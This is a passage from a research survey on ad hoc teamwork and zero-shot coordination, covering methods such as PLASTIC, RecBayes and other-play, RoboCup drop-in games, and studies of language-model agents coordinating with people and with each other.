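Suppose one type of teammate usually goes to the nearest item and another prefers the most valuable one. The agent initially considers both types equally likely. The teammate then steps towards the nearest item, which the first type would do with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. The probability that the teammate is the first type rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A second such step would raise it to 0.9.

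The agent then chooses the action with the best expected long-term result, given these probabilities. This may not be the best action with the most likely type. Suppose that after the first step, going north would earn 10 with the first type and nothing with the second, going south would do the reverse, and staying in the middle would earn 8 with either. North is worth 7.5 on average, south 2.5 and the middle 8, so the agent should stay in the middle.

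Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their method in level-based foraging, a game in which agents may have to combine their strength to collect an item. With only a few types on its list, their agent completed tasks more often and more efficiently than three learning algorithms.

Bayes' rule can only compare the types on the list, though. Suppose the teammate belongs to neither type and steps towards the nearest item with probability 0.6. Over many observations, the second type fits slightly better than the first, so the agent will become almost certain of it and keep predicting 0.3. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy cite a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in support of their method, but it guarantees correct predictions in the long run only if the agent gives some probability to every type that can occur.

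To remedy this, they add "conceptual types", for which designers describe how a teammate might see the situation and the agent works out the behaviour from what it observes. They also give recent actions more weight, so that the agent detects when a teammate changes type. Both remedies need observations, which may be scarce in a short encounter.

PLASTIC, a framework that Samuel Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, builds its list of teammate types from past experience. According to Mirsky and colleagues, the types came from programs that many students had written for an assignment. One version, PLASTIC-Policy, records how situations changed while the agent worked with each earlier team. When the agent joins a new team, it finds the recorded situation from each earlier team that is most like the current one, then compares what followed it with what the new team does next. The closer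 the match, the higher the probability it assigns to the new team behaving like that earlier one.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) removes PLASTIC's need for a full view of the environment. The agent first practises with each known team on each known task and learns a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each combination. A neural network learns to recognise the combination from the agent's own actions and limited observations. When the agent joins a team, it mixes its policies in proportion to the network's probabilities. In the example above, it would go north three times in four and south otherwise, earning 6.25 on average instead of 8. This loss disappears once the network identifies the team with certainty.

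Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes with the replacement step from Evaluate, in foraging and in a game where predators surround a prey. They scored each agent on a scale where 1 matches the original teammate and 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and considered 0.90 near-optimal. One version of RecBayes reached that level in 10 of the 12 settings, and another in 11. But random agents are so slow that large delays barely lower the score. In one foraging setting, the original team finished in about 9 steps and the team with RecBayes in about 34, which still scored 0.94. A similar agent that knew the task in advance needed about 22 steps, so identifying the task explains only part of the delay.

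Ribeiro and colleagues exclude entirely new teams and tasks from their study of RecBayes, so it leaves the problem of the missing type unsolved. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of types with a list of abilities that a partner may or may not have. The agent simulates how the pair would act under different combinations of abilities and keeps the combinations that best match what happened. Ten abilities can describe 1,024 different partners. In later tasks, the agent can reuse what it has learned, but it can't infer an ability that its designers left off the list.

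### Drop-in soccer

In 2010, Stone and colleagues suggested that RoboCup could test ad hoc teamwork through pick-up games, and three of its leagues held such games in 2013. The organisers formed each team from randomly chosen players entered by different participants (MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues, *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*). Nobody knew their teammates or opponents before a game, and the programmers could not coordinate in advance.

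In the Standard Platform League, where everyone uses the same model of humanoid robot, the 2013 event was optional and only six of the league's teams took part. The league added a full Drop-in Player Competition in 2014. According to Genter, Stone and Laue (2015), it involved 23 organisations and 300 minutes of play, with up to ten robots in each game. They knew of no larger experiment on ad hoc teamwork with robots. Wikipedia's *RoboCup Standard Platform League* lists the winners:

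| Year | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | B-Human | Nao-Team HTWK | Nao Devils Dortmund |
| 2015 | Nao-Team HTWK | B-Human | Nao Devils Dortmund |
| 2016 | B-Human | Nao-Team HTWK | UT Austin Villa |

The same two German teams took the first two places every year, so the results probably reflect more than luck in the draw. But these teams may have done well more because of good walking and kicking than good teamwork. MacAlpine and Stone later looked for ways to separate the effects of these skills from those of teamwork in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* (2017).

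### Zero-shot coordination and other-play

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied zero-shot coordination, the problem of making independently trained agents coordinate at their first meeting. Unlike a soccer robot, which can observe its teammates throughout a game, these agents have no time to learn about each other. Their designers may agree on a general training method, but not on the strategies the agents will use.

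Agents for cooperative games usually train in self-play, with copies of themselves. The self-play score measures how well an agent does with these copies, and the cross-play score measures how well it does with agents from separate training runs. The two scores can differ greatly because agents that train together can settle on arbitrary conventions that agents from other runs may not share.

In Hu and colleagues' simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn its payoff; otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine and always earns 1. But the nine differ only in their arbitrary labels, so agents from separate training runs have a one in nine chance of matching, and their expected payoff is 0.11. Both would do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, which each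 can single out because no other lever has that payoff.

Other-play leads agents to this choice. The designers list the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave it otherwise unchanged. During training, the agent's partner follows the same strategy π, but under a randomly chosen relabelling φ. If J is the expected score, the two methods maximise different things:

```
self-play:     J(π1, π2)
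other-play:    average of J(π1, φ(π2)) over all relabellings φ
```

A convention such as "always pull the third lever" fails in other-play because the partner's third lever may be the agent's seventh, but the 0.9 lever is the same under every relabelling.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. The relabellings swap the card colours. For each training method they trained 12 agents, with four network designs and three runs of each:

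| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played very well with their training partners but very badly with each other. One agent would hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner would take the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play recovered most of the lost performance and barely reduced performance in self-play. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, helped even more, apparently because it led them to rely on the actual cards instead of private codes, and combining it with other-play gave the best result.

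Other-play requires designers to know a game's symmetries, which are hard to find when the game is complex. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a series of agents, called levels, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea earlier and never reached 3 points in cross-play, but Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at once. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents instead discover useful symmetries.

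Cross-play tests usually pair agents trained with the same code, but real designers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore built 22 variants of an other-play program and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants, so the differences in code hardly mattered. However, all the variants came from one research group and used the same underlying learning algorithm.

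Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. That fits their broader definition of ad hoc teamwork, but Stone and colleagues had already assumed perfectly aligned goals in 2010. Hu and colleagues draw a more useful distinction. In zero-shot coordination, the partner's designers are trying to solve the same problem, so a good method can work because both sides use it. An ad hoc agent must work with teammates whose designers never considered it, but it usually has time to learn about them.

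### Controlling several agents

A company may own several robots that have to work alongside another company's. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), by Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, defines a version of the problem for this case, in which the designer controls a varying number of agents in a team of fixed size and the rest are unfamiliar. The problem becomes ordinary ad hoc teamwork when the designer controls only one agent, and ordinary team training when the designer controls them all.

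A small game shows why copying a good ad hoc agent may not be enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Unfamiliar agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the designer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does, so it has nothing to learn. If the designer controls two agents and gives both the same rule, the best rule is to choose 1 with probability 1/3, and the team still wins with probability 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the third agent chooses 0, which has probability 2/3.

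Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, trains the controlled agents together. Each agent learns to summarise its teammates' behaviour from what it has seen and adjusts its actions accordingly. The five test tasks were a pursuit game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II, and POAM ended with higher scores than the alternatives in three of them. Copies of an agent that had trained as the only controlled one did well in only some tasks.

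POAM scored lower with teammates it had not trained with, even though they came from the same five learning algorithms as its training partners. Its training also uses a record of what the unfamiliar teammates observe and do. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such records to the critic as well, a network that estimates future rewards during training. The results are equal to or better than those with a critic that sees only the controlled agents' histories. In a warehouse, the other company would have to share its robots' data before the robots worked together, which is some of the preparation that ad hoc teamwork was meant to avoid.

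## Tests with people and with language-model agents (from 2019)

Most partners in the tests so far were programs. People are harder to work with because their habits are not programmed and may change during a game. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in 2019 with the cooking game Overcooked, which has since become a standard test of how well agents cooperate with people.

### Cooking with people

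In the research version of the game, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it. Both players receive the same reward for each delivery, and researchers usually treat a high reward as a sign of good cooperation. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption.

The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot study, and paired them with four agents called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Each agent had trained with a varied population of simulated partners. The teams played in two kitchens, one where neither cook can make soup alone and one where each can, but the pair would work faster if one cook passed onions to the other across a counter.

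The measure of cooperation is what Biswas and colleagues call constructive interdependence. It occurs when one player's action creates a condition that the other's action needs, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. Such a hand-over counts only if the onion ends up in a soup and the players are not just passing it back and forth. The table shows the averages for teams of one person and one agent:

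| Agent | Reward, help optional | Useful hand-overs | Human offers ignored | Reward, help required | Useful hand-overs | Human offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

COLE received more reward in the kitchen where it cooperated less. Reward and useful hand-overs were only weakly correlated where cooperation was optional (r = 0.19) and strongly correlated where it was required (r = 0.81), partly because no team can deliver a soup in the second case without hand-overs.

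The share of ignored offers may be too high, because a person who puts an onion on the counter may intend to pick it up again. In a test that avoids this problem, a scripted partner always put onions on the counter for the agent to use. HSP and FCP never took one, and COLE took only about one in nine.

In preliminary training runs, Biswas and colleagues gave three of the agents a bonus for useful hand-overs. The hand-overs increased and the task reward stayed about the same. This suggests that the agents had ignored their partners because nothing in their training encouraged them to do otherwise, though these runs did not include people.

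### Guidelines for mixed teams

Overcooked players can communicate only through their actions. A language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model, can also discuss the task with its human teammates. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) presents 24 guidelines for teams of people and these agents.

They began with a workshop for 15 experts, then extracted 481 recommendations from 93 papers on people working with language models. They grouped these into 27 guidelines and asked ten more experts to use them to prevent a failure in an imagined team. In response, they merged overlapping guidelines, leaving 24.

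Each guideline is meant for the agent, the human teammate, the team's designer or the organisation around the team. For example, the agent should keep its communication simple and focused on action. The human should use prompts that help check the agent's output, and the organisation should audit the team periodically.

The experts' comments also changed the content. One draft guideline was that agents should explain their output so that people could verify it. Some experts worried that explanations would make people rely on the agent too much, so the final version is that agents should provide data sources, signs of uncertainty and ways to give feedback.

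The experts found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work, but less relevant to a travel assistant, where it was unclear who the team was. They judged the guidelines by reading and discussing them, so the study does not show that teams perform better when they follow the guidelines.

### Half a maze each

Language-model agents also have to work with each other, and agents that do a task well alone may not do it well together. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, but the two copies together showed every square. The agents had to agree on each move and could discuss the maze freely for up to 50 turns.

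The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents completed. If that route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Moving away from the goal can make the score negative.

Davidson and colleagues also gave both half-maps to a single agent, to check whether the drop in the joint score came simply from difficulty combining them. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two half-maps than with one complete map. Nearly all the models did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves, including many that solved the mazes almost perfectly alone.

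One pair of agents, both running Grok 3, failed because they ordered coordinates differently. The first gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the problem.

Better opening messages can prevent such mistakes. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. In its opening message, o3 typically defined the coordinates, gave its starting position and asked for the information it lacked. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

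Even a single opening message from o3 helped a great deal when a weaker model took over for the rest of the dialogue. o3 had seen only half the maze at that point, so it could not have revealed the whole solution. Bringing o3 in after two weaker agents had talked for several turns helped less.

### Do newer models still struggle?

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In their game, ALEM, teams of three explore, trade, make tools and fight in a large world. Some tasks require several players to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one player starts a job and another must finish it within a short time.

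The models averaged about 6% of the maximum reward. That figure needs context, because three of the researchers also scored far below the maximum when they played as a team. These are the results at the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum for each kind of task:

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
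| Average of the 13 models | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents trained on the game for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Three researchers, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but much worse at coordination. Gemini, without any training on the game, matched the specially trained agents and came close to the human team. But the humans played only 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so they would probably have scored more with more time.

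Tessera and colleagues also tested six teams that combined different models. All six did worse on coordination than the same models had done on average in teams of identical copies, by 3.3 percentage points overall, though five did better on ordinary tasks. As with the Hanabi agents in cross-play, a model's results with copies of itself can overstate how well it will coordinate with others.

### The cat, the dog and the light

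In ALEM, many things can go wrong at once. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller games to isolate the causes of failure. In one, Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

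Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game at once for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

If the players had agreed that "on" means "cat", the light would earn them 10 points every time. But they have never met, and "on means dog" would work equally well. Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends:

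```
Alice signals, Bob guesses:    p × 10  +  (1 − p) × (−10)   =   20p − 10
Alice removes the wall:        −5 + 10                      =   5
```

With no shared convention, *p* is ½, so signalling earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5. Signalling is better only if *p* is above 0.75.

Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, but then chose "on means cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural reading. Some models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall.

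When the researchers told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, most coordinated even worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and turned on the light for both animals in the rest. It acted as if its copy would follow the same convention, but it had no consistent convention.

Newer models gave mixed results. The table shows how often they removed the wall at three settings for how much reasoning they do before answering:

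| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, Claude Opus 5 the most, but GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 to 0.9, because the model more often assumed a convention that did not exist.

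Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same written principles, which were to avoid any signal they could replace with an equally good one and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. Other-play builds a similar idea into training, whereas these agents only had to read it. Four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored exactly 5 in every pairing. Examples of good coordination from other games did not have this effect.

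The same principles lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, where players can develop a convention as they go. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83 points out of 100 without the principles and 50 with them, because they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round. Hayler and colleagues consider this excessive caution better than relying on fragile conventions. The loss seems too large in this game, because the GPT-5.2 pairs scored below 50 in only 16% of games without the principles.

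### Options that stand out

A focal point is an option that people or agents choose without communicating because it stands out. For example, people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger often choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can coordinate this way. One of its authors, Sarit Kraus, helped develop SharedPlans and pose the ad hoc teamwork challenge.

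The 28 multiple-choice questions came from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Suppose ten players each have four options, and six players choose one option while the other four choose another. The probability that two of them match is 42/90, or 0.47, so the score is 1.87. Choosing at random would give about 1.

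When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people drew on several kinds of cue, including cultural ones, while the models mostly chose options in the middle. More reasoning did not reliably help. One model sometimes wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random.

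Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above in both sets. The score measures how often models agree with other models, and how often people agree with other people. Models could agree on one answer while people agree on another, so a high score does not guarantee that a model would coordinate well with a person.

These results are consistent with the failures in Cat and Dog because the two tests reward different things. A 60% chance of making matching choices would be excellent on a question with ten options. In Cat and Dog, the same chance makes signalling worth only 2 points, less than half of what the pair could get by removing the wall. The questions have no such safe alternative, so an agent loses nothing by trying the most obvious answer.

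The two conventions in Cat and Dog are also equally good, so an agent can prefer one only because of its labels. Some agents wrote programs for the game that put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", which pairs "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, the labels were letters and numbers, and nearly all the programs matched them in the same order. These programs scored almost the full 10 points, while a method that ignored the labels would have scored a guaranteed 8.

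Coordination becomes difficult again when two options stand out for different reasons. In a game where one lever paid slightly more and another was marked with a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Both choices are reasonable, but two agents will fail to coordinate if each makes a different one.

### Do these teams need mutual belief?

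The older theories help explain these failures. In Cat and Dog, Alice and Bob both want the highest score and have read the same rules, so they share a goal. But in SharedPlans terms, they have no mutual belief about the recipe, because they have not agreed on what the light means. The Grok 3 agents in the maze had the same problem with their coordinates.

Another failure occurred in the maze task, where either agent could end the dialogue with a set phrase. Cohere's Command A sometimes did so after wrongly concluding that the pair had reached the goal. Joint intention theory's concept of a joint persistent goal suggests requiring both agents to confirm that the task is finished, which would at least have given the partner a chance to object.

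Yurrita and colleagues likewise argue that teams of people and language-model agents need both explicit commitments and norms backed by rewards and sanctions, to make the agents easier to control. They propose borrowing these from earlier multi-agent research but do not test them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that agents need to build a shared understanding. When Tessera and colleagues stopped the Gemini agents in ALEM from sending messages, the agents' coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while their score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. The agents had used messages to choose joint targets, assign actions and agree on timing. In the maze dialogues, Davidson and colleagues found that pairs who did more to establish common ground, for instance by confirming the start and the goal, tended to get further. This correlation held after they allowed for differences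 such as model family and route length, but it does not establish cause.

But building that understanding takes a lot of computation. A language model normally has to process the whole dialogue again before each new message. In a dialogue of 50 messages with 100 words each, it processes about 122,500 words in total, and doubling the number of messages roughly quadruples that total. Pynadath and Tambe had already shown with their helicopter example that a team can get a higher reward by leaving a teammate uninformed when messages carry a penalty.

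Agents can also arrange a task so that they need less agreement. When Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and no longer has to know what she would have meant by the light. Similarly, the ALEM agents found it easier to finish a job that a teammate had started than to act at the same time. The next player can see a half-finished job and the time left to complete it. To act simultaneously, the agents had to agree in advance on a target, their positions and the exact step. Gemini, the best model, earned only 18% of the available reward on the strictest of these simultaneous tasks, and the next-best models earned 9%.
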